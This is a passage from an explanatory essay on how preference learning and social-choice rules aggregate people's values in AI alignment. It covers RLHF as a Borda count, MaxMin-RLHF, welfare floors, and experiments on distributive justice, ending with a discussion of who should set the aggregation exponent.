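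*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this procedure ranks answers by their Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of annotators who prefer it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

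| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most annotators prefer A. Without C in the sample, A would have won. C might be just a clumsy rewording of B, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that language models produce many such near-copies. They add that many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before training. This amounts to a different voting rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. A would come first under this rule because it wins both.

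Neither rule accounts for how much each person stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of welfare if the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20%, who are low-income students, each gain 10. For every five users, mentioning it adds 10 − 4 = 6 units, but four of the five would prefer the answer that leaves it out. Their comparisons would be the same if each low-income student gained 1,000 units. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from such comparisons, however many it has. The consensus at p = 1 has the same weakness.

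The strength of the final training stage, which developers set to limit the model's drift, also affects how much of the minority's view survives. If two answers were equally likely before this stage and 60% of annotators prefer the first, the formula from Halpern and colleagues implies that an ideally trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time at a strength of 1. This matches the annotators' shares, as p = 2 does with yes-or-no data. The model gives the first answer 88% of the time at a strength of 5 and almost always at 20.

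### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed an egalitarian alternative:

1. Choose a number of groups and start with a reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices.
3. Refit each reward model to its members' choices, and repeat step 2 until the groups settle.
4. Calculate the language model's average reward from each group's reward model, and find the group with the lowest.
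5. Train the language model a little further towards that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drift, then return to step 4.

They first tested this on GPT-2, a small early language model, which wrote film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case, because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone. It shows that pooling can neglect a minority even when its wishes conflict with nobody else's, but not what happens when groups want opposite things, as the residents with the camera do.

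The second test used Tulu2-7B, a larger model but still small by current standards, with GPT-4 playing the annotators. It covered three pairs of groups with different preferences. When set to find two groups, the method sorted every user correctly after four rounds. In one pair, the researchers also varied the groups' relative sizes. With equal groups, a pooled reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices correctly. When the first group was ten times larger, that figure fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

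GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's on 50 prompts. These are averages over the three pairs:

| Training method | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, first group ten times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Worst-served group | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The new method helped the second group without visibly hurting the first. However, it also beat pooled training when the groups were equal in size and there was no minority to protect. Part of the gain therefore probably came from fitting separate reward models, regardless of the rule used to combine them. All the baselines used pooled rewards, so comparisons with them can't separate the effect of fitting separate models from the effect of the combining rule. Each win rate also has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, because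 there were only 50 prompts.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. It compares a pooled model with one trained for a single group, and shows that the minimum gap in how well they serve that group grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinctive. This is a good reason to expect pooling to fail small groups. But if two groups want incompatible things, any single model, even one trained for the worst-served group, must disappoint at least one of them.

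Later work supports the diagnosis but finds problems with the remedy. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also found that averaging neglects minority groups, though only in reward learning on controlled data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) points out that if the worst-served group has supplied little data, that group's reward model may be poor, and the method would then train the language model towards a bad estimate of what the group wants. It proposes using everyone's comparisons to learn features that all groups share. *MPO* (2025) adds that competing objectives can make training unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

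*APPA* (2026) compares three ways to combine groups' rewards: taking the average, using only the worst-served group's reward, and a compromise with adjustable weights. The average can hide a badly served group. The worst-group rule gives no weight to the other groups at each step and may stall once the worst-served group improves. The compromise gives extra weight to groups with a history of low rewards, then returns to a plain average when the groups are nearly equal. On one test, the compromise scored at least 0.999 out of 1 on a fairness index, but that index measures only how equal the groups' rewards are, so it would be just as high if the model served every group equally badly.

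Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious rule that doesn't need groups. Half of the comparisons in their data judged which answer was more helpful and half judged which was less harmful, but the reward model wasn't given this information. It predicted a range of scores for each answer, and the researchers ranked answers by a score near the bottom of that range. An answer that was excellent by one standard and terrible by the other therefore ranked low. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, an ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% under the cautious rule. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

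### Welfare as a linear problem

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) put several of these rules into one framework. They assume that each person's preferences are a list of weights on features of the options. A system's "impact" is how far its choices favour each feature, compared with choosing by coin toss.

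For example, a system must choose which of two patients gets a kidney. The first would gain 4 more years of life but has waited 2 fewer years. If the system picks the first patient with probability 0.9, which is 0.4 above a coin toss, its impact is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on years gained and 0.4 × −2 = −0.8 on years waited. Someone who gives these features weights of 1 and 0.5 has a welfare of 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 1 has a welfare of 0.32 − 0.8 = −0.48 and would have preferred the coin toss.

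Each person's welfare is their weights multiplied by the impact, so total welfare is a linear function of the impact. The possible impacts form a flat-sided shape, so finding the utilitarian optimum is a linear programme. A guarantee such as "nobody may do worse than under a coin toss" adds only one linear condition per person. The solution still maximises a weighted sum of welfare, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below this guaranteed floor. Raising everyone's floor as high as possible gives maximin, with total welfare breaking ties.

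In this framework, pooled training has the same average effect as picking a random annotator for each question and copying their choice. This fits the earlier example of weak training, in which the model reproduced the annotators' shares. If annotators always choose the option they prefer, and each has the same influence on every question, the result is a "random dictatorship", under which nobody gains by lying. If their choices are noisy, the data also reflect how strong their preferences are, so they can gain by exaggerating.

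Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's choices in four domains to estimate how much total welfare a random dictatorship loses compared with the utilitarian optimum. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a question, where 1 means unanimity.

| Domain | Majority margin | Choices the linear model predicted | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
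| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Language model answers | 0.60 | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The more evenly people were divided, the more welfare the random dictatorship lost. In theory the loss can approach 100% if a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak opposite one, as with the Pell Grant. The figure for trolley problems, which ask which of two groups to save, is the least reliable because the linear model predicted only 60% of those choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be noise.

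The data on language model answers came from 2,387 annotators. The utilitarian optimum, pooled training and the random dictatorship each left some of them worse off than a coin toss would have. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people.

### Rewards without a common scale

The worst-group rule has a basic measurement problem. A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores would leave the predictions unchanged. But it could change which group has the lowest average, and therefore which group the method of Chakraborty and colleagues trains for. This is an especially severe form of the difficulty of comparing welfare levels between people.

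Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid that problem by measuring everyone's welfare from the same coin toss. The size of a person's weights is still questionable because it depends on how consistently they chose. Someone who picks one option 88% of the time gets a gap of 2 between the options' scores, while someone who picks it 73% of the time gets a gap of 1. The sum therefore gives more influence to people who choose more consistently, even if they care no more about the outcome.

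Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, object to adding up rewards for a similar reason. Doubling one person's rewards doesn't change which policy that person wants, but it can change which policy has the highest total. (A policy here is a complete rule for how a system acts.) They propose using ranks instead, where a policy's rank for a person is the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. Several voting rules then become usable:

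- Borda count adds up the ranks.
- Quantile fairness guarantees everyone at least a certain rank.
- The proportional veto core lets any x% of people veto x% of the policies.

In the experiments by Alamdari and colleagues, quantile fairness did especially well on measures of fairness.

These rules give different results for the five residents. Suppose every grade from 0 to 1 is a possible policy. The four who favour safety can veto 80% of the grades, which leaves those from 0.1 to 0.3. The fifth can veto 20%, which removes everything below 0.2. The proportional veto core therefore runs from 0.2 to 0.3, so the camera records. Making the lowest rank as high as possible gives 0.5, because every resident prefers that grade to exactly half of the others. The egalitarian consensus based on distances was 0.55, a slight preference for privacy, so using ranks changes the result to indifference.

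Using ranks still requires comparing people, since it treats two people with equally high ranks as equally well served. Ranks also depend on which policies count as possible, just as B's victory over A depended on the presence of C.

### Totals, worst-off groups and proportional shares

According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, the choice of goal depends partly on what data developers collect. If the goal is total welfare, comparisons can be enough to get within a known factor of the optimum. That factor gets worse as annotators' choices become more decisive, because a person who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is. In the worst case, when choices are very decisive, the factor for pooled training is at least about twice as large as necessary. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose answers are preferred as often as possible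 even against its strongest rival, achieves the best possible guarantee.

Egalitarian goals need more information. If half the annotators choose each answer, they might all be indifferent, or they might be two camps with strong opposing preferences. One comparison per annotator can't distinguish these cases, although an egalitarian would treat them very differently. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough. Common practice falls short of this. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) notes that training methods often assume that all annotators have the same preferences.

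Developers can pursue proportional goals by fitting several reward models that together match the distribution of opinion in the population. The system can then use a different one each time or show several answers side by side. This approach suits creative writing, where variety is welcome, but not safety rules that have to hold every time. For example, a model would protect almost nobody if it refused only 80% of requests to explain how to make a weapon.

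### What carries over to value systems

Merging explicit value systems avoids some of these difficulties. The grades share a numerical scale, even if equal distances on it don't mean equal losses of welfare. The organiser also knows who gave each grade, whereas developers often have to infer the groups and guess how many there are. The average of an inferred group can hide a member who is badly served, as national averages did in the European data.

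The rule is also easier to see when an organiser writes it down by setting p = 1 or p = infinity. In language model training, the rule depends on who the annotators are, which answers they compare and how strongly developers train on the results. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that pooled training already gives people different weights through the choice of annotators, so a laboratory sets a rule even if nobody there discusses one.

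Their welfare floors would transfer well. An organiser could minimise the total distance while keeping everyone within a fixed limit of the consensus. For the five residents, a limit of 0.6 gives a consensus of 0.3, and a limit of 0.5 gives 0.4. The results are the same in the town with 4,000 residents against one, whereas any given p between 1 and infinity protects the dissenter much less there than among the five. A limit is also easier to explain to a resident than p = 7. But residents can still move the consensus by exaggerating. If the fifth resident claimed a grade of 1 instead of 0.9, the consensus would move by 0.1 under either limit. No consensus can satisfy a limit below 0.35.

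## Which rule people choose when asked

Most groups of students asked to pick a rule for dividing income chose to guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximize the average. In a later experiment, people directing an AI assistant mostly chose to help the worst-off, but they had no option that combined a minimum with a high total. In a third experiment, people judging compromises between groups preferred the proposal with the largest product of benefits to the one with the largest sum. None of these experiments tested how people would merge value systems, so the results are only indirect evidence about the exponent p.

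### A high average with a floor

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested what Harsanyi and Rawls had predicted about people who don't know their own position. They ran 98 sessions, each with five university students, in the United States, Canada and Poland. The standard session had three stages:

1. The students read about four rules and took a test on them. The rules were to make the lowest income as high as possible (maximin), to maximise the average, to maximise the average with a guaranteed floor, or to maximise the average with a limit on the gap between richest and poorest.
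2. Each student chose a rule in four trial problems, then drew a slip from a bag. The slip gave their income class, and they earned $1 for every $10,000 of income.
3. The group discussed the rules, usually for about 25 minutes, and tried to agree unanimously by secret ballot. Their rule decided which income distributions they could receive, and a random draw again gave each student a class. If they failed to agree, they received a distribution picked at random.

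The sample problem in the booklet shows how the rules differ. The table gives incomes in thousands of dollars. The class shares come from *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which adapts the experiment for AI agents, and the averages are calculated from those shares.

| Income class | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (5%) | 32 | 28 | 31 | 21 |
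| Medium high (10%) | 27 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Medium (50%) | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Medium low (25%) | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Low (10%) | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Average | 20.75 | 19.15 | 19.85 | 18.05 |

Maximising the average selects distribution 1, and maximin selects distribution 4. A floor of $14,000 selects distribution 3, and a $15,000 limit on the gap selects distribution 2. Going from distribution 3 to 4 raises the lowest income by $1,000 but lowers the average by $1,800.

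Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 63 chose a floor, ten chose the highest average and only one chose maximin. Some of these groups divided losses from a $40 credit, and some had instructions that never mentioned justice. Students who wanted a floor said that nobody should go hungry, but many worried that a high one would discourage effort. One asked, "Why would I want to work really hard and give them my money?" In most sessions income came from a random draw and hard work couldn't raise it, so the students were evidently thinking about real economies as well as the game.

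Polish researchers repeated the standard experiment in Warsaw, under a communist government. Nine of the twelve groups that agreed on a rule chose a floor, as did all 14 comparable groups in North America. Seven other Polish groups failed to agree, probably because their sessions ended after the first deadlock. *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality*, by Allard and Cova, cites a 1987 paper by Frohlich and colleagues in which 25 of 29 groups chose a floor and none chose maximin. The book draws on that earlier work, so the 1987 paper isn't independent confirmation.

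The floor also had a built-in advantage, because it covers a range of rules. A floor of zero is the same as maximising the average, and the highest feasible floor is the same as maximin. At the three North American sites, the average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300. A floor that low rules out none of the distributions in the sample problem, so it selects distribution 1, as maximising the average does. The floor changes the outcome in another of the book's examples, where the poorest class gets $6,000 if the average is maximised, $10,000 with a $10,000 floor and $13,000 under maximin.

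The stakes were tiny compared with those Rawls had in mind. Because students were paid $1 for every $10,000, someone in the lowest class would earn only ten cents more from distribution 4 than from distribution 3. A student could sensibly ignore a ten-cent difference and still want strong protection against a lifetime of poverty.

### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people online for five studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from separate fields, some much denser than others. The other three players were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Each participant chose a rule for an AI assistant that would add to the harvest. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant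 helping players who already had dense fields, or help the most disadvantaged players.

Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others were behind a veil of ignorance. The table shows how much the veil increased the odds of choosing to help the worst-off. An odds ratio of 2.6, for example, would turn an even split into 72% in favour.

| Study | People recruited | Version | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
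|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Basic, larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time video game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Rules called only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No clear effect |

The best estimate comes from the two large studies, which found a moderate effect. Study 5 suggests that the effect depends partly on wording. Without the phrase "most disadvantaged", the veil made no clear difference, even though a bar chart still showed participants what each rule would do.

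After the round, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which rule they would choose next time. Some people now had a selfish reason to switch, because the rule that had helped them before no longer would. In study 2, among those who had first chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of the veil group kept to that choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among those who had first chosen the biggest harvest, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept to it. So the veil seems to have strengthened people's commitment to helping the worst-off, but not to their chosen rule in general. But the second choice was hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by keeping to their rule. In studies 4 and 5, the veil had no clear effect on whether people kept to their choice.

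Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness drove these choices more than fear of ending up in a bad position. In study 1, whether people behind the veil mentioned fairness in explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in what they chose, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. This comparison is biased toward fairness because participants gave their explanations after choosing, and anyone who has just decided to help the worst-off is likely to call it fair. Mentions of fairness predicted choices even in study 4, which involved no other people.

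The rule was also less extreme than maximin. In the video game, it mainly helped the players in the two poorer positions, while the other rule mainly helped those in the two richer ones. Someone behind the veil therefore had an even chance of being helped under either rule.

### Multiplying benefits

The Nash product multiplies everyone's gains:

u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

Each u is what a person or group gains compared with having no agreement, and the best option has the largest product of these gains. Doubling one person's gain exactly makes up for halving another's. In the following example, three equally large groups would wait fewer days for a medical appointment, and each rule picks a different proposal.

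| Proposal | Days saved by each group | Sum | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 1 | **201** | 10,000 | 1 |
| B | 60, 60, 20 | 140 | **72,000** | 20 |
| C | 30, 30, 30 | 90 | 27,000 | **30** |

Under the product rule, A loses because one group gets almost nothing, and B beats C because two groups double their gain while the third loses only a third of its gain. Under a floor rule, any of the three could win, depending on whether the floor is 1, 20 or 30 days.

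Which option has the largest product depends on the starting point from which gains are measured. If that point were worse, so that every number in the table was 50 higher, A would have the largest product. The starting point also matters for the five residents with the entrance camera. Multiplying their distances from the consensus wouldn't work, because a single resident in perfect agreement would make the product zero, so an organiser would have to multiply gains over some baseline instead. With a baseline distance of 1, the largest possible, this is the same as Atkinson's formula at ε = 1, which gave a consensus of 0.2. With a baseline of 0.7, which is how far away each camp would be if the other got its way, the best consensus is 0.34, as at p = 2, and the camera records with either baseline.

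In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to advise an imaginary health department. Each question described three proposals and what three equally large groups would gain from each, such as shorter waits, cheaper visits or extra years of life. Participants picked the "best compromise". Some saw charts that showed the sum of the groups' gains as an area or the product as a volume. A random guess would pick any given proposal 33% of the time.

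| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the shared proposal when both rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

People favoured the product even when the chart displayed the sum. Without charts, they often missed a proposal that was best by both rules, so those answers are less reliable. Only 20% of applicants passed the entry test, so the participants were unusually good at reading charts.

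The percentages come from scenarios in which every gain was 1, 51 or 101. With those numbers, the sum and the product clearly conflict only when one proposal gives all three groups 51 and another gives two groups 101 and the third 1. Maximin, like the product, selects the equal proposal, and so would anyone who just likes equal shares. The answers therefore show strong opposition to leaving one group with almost nothing, but they don't show that people prefer the product in particular.

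Moore and colleagues found the same pattern with random gains between 1 and 101. They also report that people preferred the product to maximin when the two rules disagreed. This preference must have shown up mainly with the random gains. When gains can only be 1, 51 or 101, the product never selects a proposal whose smallest gain is lower than another proposal's, so it can differ from maximin only when maximin is tied. Moore and colleagues don't think participants were multiplying in their heads, and they leave open how people reached their answers.

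### Language models as judges

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to several language models, replacing the charts with written calculations. When the sum and product rules favoured different proposals, GPT-4 chose the one with the largest product between 83% and 93% of the time and never chose the one with the largest sum. But when both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it only 40% to 65% of the time, whereas a model applying the product rule would have chosen it every time. GPT-4 may instead have been choosing the equal proposal, which was always available when the two rules clearly conflicted. It could usually work out the largest sum or product when asked to directly, so arithmetic was probably not the main obstacle.

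These models are now several generations old, and newer tests gave different results. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), every model maximised the sum when asked for an allocation "acceptable by all", for the most desirable one, or simply for an allocation. Asking for a fair allocation changed the results, but they still seldom matched what people chose. The tasks differ, since the models in this paper had to divide goods and GPT-4 had to choose between three ready-made proposals. Still, an organiser may get a different rule by asking a model for a fair division than by asking for one everyone can accept.

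*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) evaluates models as rulers who distribute welfare within a community, a role closer to the one an AI system would have if it applied a merged value system. To find out what principle lies behind a model's answers, Neuman proposes comparing its choices when it has no assigned identity, when it is told that it is rich or poor, and when it doesn't know which position it will occupy. Neuman also proposes using invented groups, with names like "Orins" and "Belans", so that the model can't fall back on familiar opinions about real ones. If its choices changed only when real group names appeared, it would be responding to the names rather than to who was worst off.

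### Why the results differ

The income and AI experiments probably differ mainly in the rules they offered. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two, so anyone who wanted both a decent minimum and a large total had to give up one of them. Many of the people who chose to help the worst-off might have preferred a floor, and the researchers suggest testing one.

The rule people choose also depends on what they are dividing. Students discussing income thought about effort and reward, and some felt that high earners deserved to keep what they made. But the players with poor fields had been unlucky, and nobody had earned a shorter wait for the doctor, so people had less reason to accept large inequalities in those two cases.

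*Biases in choices about fairness* points out that a veil also turns inequality into a personal risk, so a choice behind it reflects both a view of inequality and an attitude to risk. The people advising the health department had nothing at stake, so they were judging only what happened to others. Allard and Cova describe an experiment by Aguiar and colleagues in which people judging as impartial spectators made more egalitarian decisions on average than people behind a veil. Both positions are supposed to be impartial, so a result from either one can't settle what impartial people would choose.

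### What a popular rule can justify

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that the floor has some ethical authority. They say that no philosopher can work out alone what a varied group would agree on, and that a rule has a claim to be fair if people from different backgrounds choose it without knowing who will benefit. Agreement between students in Warsaw and Manitoba is decent evidence that the floor doesn't just reflect one country's politics. But a veil hides only people's own interests from them, so they keep any prejudices they had. Neuman observes that a population could strongly support a discriminatory policy without making it just.

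The results also don't refute Rawls. The parties he imagines are choosing for life and can't estimate their chances, while the students were playing for a few dollars and drew their class at random. But the results still matter for his theory because, as Allard and Cova explain, he thought a theory of justice should start from people's existing moral views. Philosophers should then organise those views into principles and compare them with rival views. If hardly anyone accepts maximin for incomes even after discussing it, its defenders need to explain why.

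Allard and Cova argue that a theory meant to help people live together has to rest on reasons that ordinary citizens can accept. An organiser could therefore use such experiments to drop rules that almost everyone rejects, but not to prove that the most popular rule is right.

Applying the results to value systems requires a further inference, because everyone wants more income, more trees and shorter waits, while the residents want opposite things. A more relevant experiment would tell participants that they have a four in five chance of grading privacy over safety at 0.2 and a one in five chance of grading it at 0.9, then ask them to choose between the utilitarian consensus of 0.2, the egalitarian consensus of 0.55, and 0.3, which minimises the total distance while keeping everyone within 0.6 of the consensus.

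## Who should set the exponent

Even if such an experiment found a clear favourite, someone would still have to adopt it. An official, the stakeholders or a legislature could set the exponent p, but each option has a serious drawback. People who already know their side of a dispute tend to want the p that helps them, so a vote on p repeats the dispute. It is better to settle the rule before anyone sees the grades, and then check whether the decision depends on it.

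### An official who has seen the results

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise the decision-maker to compare results before choosing p. Their guidelines come down to four steps:

1. For each p, plot how far the consensus is from the utilitarian one and from the egalitarian one. Do this separately for preferences among values and for judgements of actions.
2. Mark the utilitarian and egalitarian zones on each plot, which meet at the transition point.
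3. Combine the plots. If a setting is utilitarian on one and egalitarian on the other, it belongs to a mixed zone.
4. Weigh the rise in the average residual against the fall in the largest.

Seeing the results before choosing the exponent p helps because some settings fail in ways that are hard to predict. In the Dutch consultation, p = 1 made every value irrelevant to every policy, and p = infinity tied all five values. An official who had promised to use either setting would have had to accept a useless consensus.

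But looking first also shows the official who wins. In the building with the entrance camera, an official can choose almost any consensus x between 0.2 and 0.55, then work backwards to the exponent that produces it:

p = 1 + ln 4 / ln((0.9 − x) / (x − 0.2))

A consensus of 0.3 needs p = 1.8, 0.45 needs p = 3.4, and 0.52 needs p = 9.1.

The guidelines do little to stop officials from choosing the exponent that gives the result they want. Step 4 doesn't specify how large a rise in the average is worth a given fall in the maximum. When p goes from 1 to infinity, the residents' average distance rises from 0.14 to 0.35 and the largest distance falls from 0.7 to 0.35. An official who wants the camera on can cite the rise in the average, and one who wants it off can cite the fall in the maximum. The zones also leave room for choice. In the European data, p = 1 and p = 2 are both in the utilitarian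 zone but produced opposite results on same-sex parenthood.

Abia and colleagues call p a "critical design decision" and leave it to the decision-maker. They suggest that the organiser of a participatory budget set p = 1 to under-represent saboteurs. An organiser who does this also decides which critics are saboteurs, and someone who sincerely thinks the budget wastes money could easily be counted as one.

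One partial remedy is for a colleague to remove the names of the values and stakeholders before the official sees the plots and residuals, which otherwise contain only numbers. The official could still see that all five values tie, but not whether privacy or safety comes first. This would work better for a city than for five neighbours, whose positions an official could probably guess.

### Letting each stakeholder name an exponent

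Salas-Molina and colleagues want to let each stakeholder choose their own exponent p. Their method minimises a weighted mixture of the distance totals for the different exponents, and the weights can reflect how many people support each exponent. Lera-Leri and colleagues also plan to let individuals choose their own exponent.

This approach separates what people value from how they think a group should treat disagreement. A resident can want the camera on and still believe that the neighbour furthest from the consensus deserves the most attention. If a single official sets p, the choice doesn't take such opinions into account.

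The difficulty is that people can name whichever p gets them the result they want. The consensus in the building rises with p, so the four residents at 0.2 do best with p = 1, and the fifth does best with p = infinity. If they all choose this way, the sum (p = 1) gets 80% of the weight. Even after rescaling, the consensus is 0.2 whenever the sum has more than 40%, so the fifth resident's choice has no effect. If two of the four named infinity out of concern for their neighbour, the sum would have exactly 40%, and every grade from 0.2 to 0.55 would tie. If a third did too, the consensus would jump to 0.55.

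The rescaling stops p = 1 from dominating the mixture, but it also replaces the original weights, which counted supporters, so an exponent with one supporter counts as much as one with four. An organiser who wants to count supporters would have to multiply the original weights by the rescaling weights.

Merging the exponents works no better. If four people choose p = 1 and one chooses p = ∞, the average is infinite, so one person could impose the egalitarian setting on everybody. The median is 1, the utilitarian setting the other four chose. Averaging 1/p instead gives p = 1.25, but the resulting consensus, 0.203, is not much of a compromise.

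### Voting and deliberation

A vote gives everyone an equal say in the rule that will bind them. But the result depends on how the votes are counted, as in the building example.

| Rule for choosing p | Exponent | Consensus | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.20 | Records |
| Smallest total distance | 1 | 0.20 | Records |
| Smallest sum of squared distances | 2 | 0.34 | Records |
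| Smallest largest distance | Infinity | 0.55 | Off |

The majority gets its way at both levels if the group votes by majority, and the fifth resident does if the group protects whoever is worst off. The residents would need another rule to choose between these two, and they would disagree about it for the same reasons. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem for constitutions in 1962, asking "How is the rule itself chosen?"

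Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, prove a related result for groups that must either accept a change or keep things as they are. A quota sets how many votes a change needs, and the same quota applies to votes on the quota itself. Suppose everyone already knows which side they are on. If the change has enough supporters to meet the quota, opponents cannot raise the quota without some of the supporters' votes. If it has too few, the supporters cannot lower the quota. A vote on the quota therefore never alters the decision.

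Discussion can bring out arguments that people had overlooked, which a vote can't do. Abia and colleagues note this benefit when they compare computed compromises with deliberation, such as citizens' assemblies. For example, the fifth resident might explain that their real worry is who can watch the footage. The group could then agree to record but let nobody open the files without a police request. No value of p would lead to that agreement, because the grades don't contain the reason for the objection.

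The same comparison lists deliberation's weaknesses. Groups may suppress dissent or push their members towards extremes, and the conclusion may depend on who takes part. Recruiting participants is also hard. Abia and colleagues describe the participatory budget in Paris as one of the most successful, yet it drew 137,622 people in 2023, about 6.5% of the population. If a group that small chose p for the whole city, it would need a good claim to represent everyone else.

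### Rules that choose themselves

Requiring consistency might stop the regress. If a group uses a rule to choose among rules and it selects a rival, the rule fails by its own standard. Economists call a rule that selects itself self-selective.

Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example with 19 voters and four options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Last |
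|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C | B | D |
| 4 | B | A | C | D |
| 5 | C | A | B | D |
| 6 | D | B | A | C |

Four well-known rules pick four different winners:

- D has the most first places, so it wins under plurality voting.
- C wins a runoff between the two options with the most first places, beating D by 13 votes to 6.
- B beats each of the others head to head, so it wins under any rule that looks for such an option.
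- A has the highest Borda count.

Now suppose the same people vote on which rule to use and care only about the results. Those who like A best put the Borda count first, which picks A, those who like B best put the head-to-head rule first, which picks B, and so on. The ballots are the same as before, with the rules' names in place of the options. Each rule therefore picks itself, so being self-selective is no reason to prefer one of these rules over another.

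Requiring a rule to pick itself in every situation and against every possible set of rivals is far too strong a demand. Koray (2000) showed this in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems* for rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous first choices. With three or more options, the only such rules that always pick themselves are dictatorships, in which one person's first choice always wins.

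Koray and Slinko show how the Borda count fails the test. Two voters rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda winner is b, with 9 points to a's 8. If the first voter were a dictator, a would win. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so when the group uses the Borda count to choose between the two rules, it picks the dictatorship.

They then limit the rivals to efficient rules, which never pick an option if everyone prefers some other one. This adds only a strange reverse dictatorship, which picks the efficient option that one person likes least. In the building, every grade from 0.2 to 0.9 is efficient. The consensus would be 0.2 if that person were the fifth resident and 0.9 if they were one of the other four. Koray and Slinko defend such a rule because its result depends on everyone's preferences, but it's hard to imagine residents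 agreeing to it.

For exponents, self-selection has the opposite problem. Every p passes, so the test can't determine which one to use. The consensus at p = 2 has, by definition, the smallest possible sum of squared distances, so residents who use squared distances to compare the consensuses from different exponents will choose p = 2. The same reasoning works for any other p, as three rows of the earlier table show. Koray's theorem doesn't apply here because it concerns rules based on rankings alone, and these rules use the sizes of the distances.

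### Deciding before the grades are in

Barbera and Jackson use a weaker test. They call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule could get enough votes, under the existing rule, to replace it. They also have people vote earlier, when they know only how likely they are to want a change.

If everyone is equally likely to want the change, everyone prefers simple majority rule to any other rule, even if each person has only a 1% chance of wanting the change. This is because people are more likely to end up in the larger group than in the smaller one. The residents could reason similarly if they chose p before knowing who would disagree with whom. Like Harsanyi's impartial observer, they would choose p = 1 to minimise their expected distance. If they worried more about large distances, they could agree on a higher p, provided they were all equally cautious.

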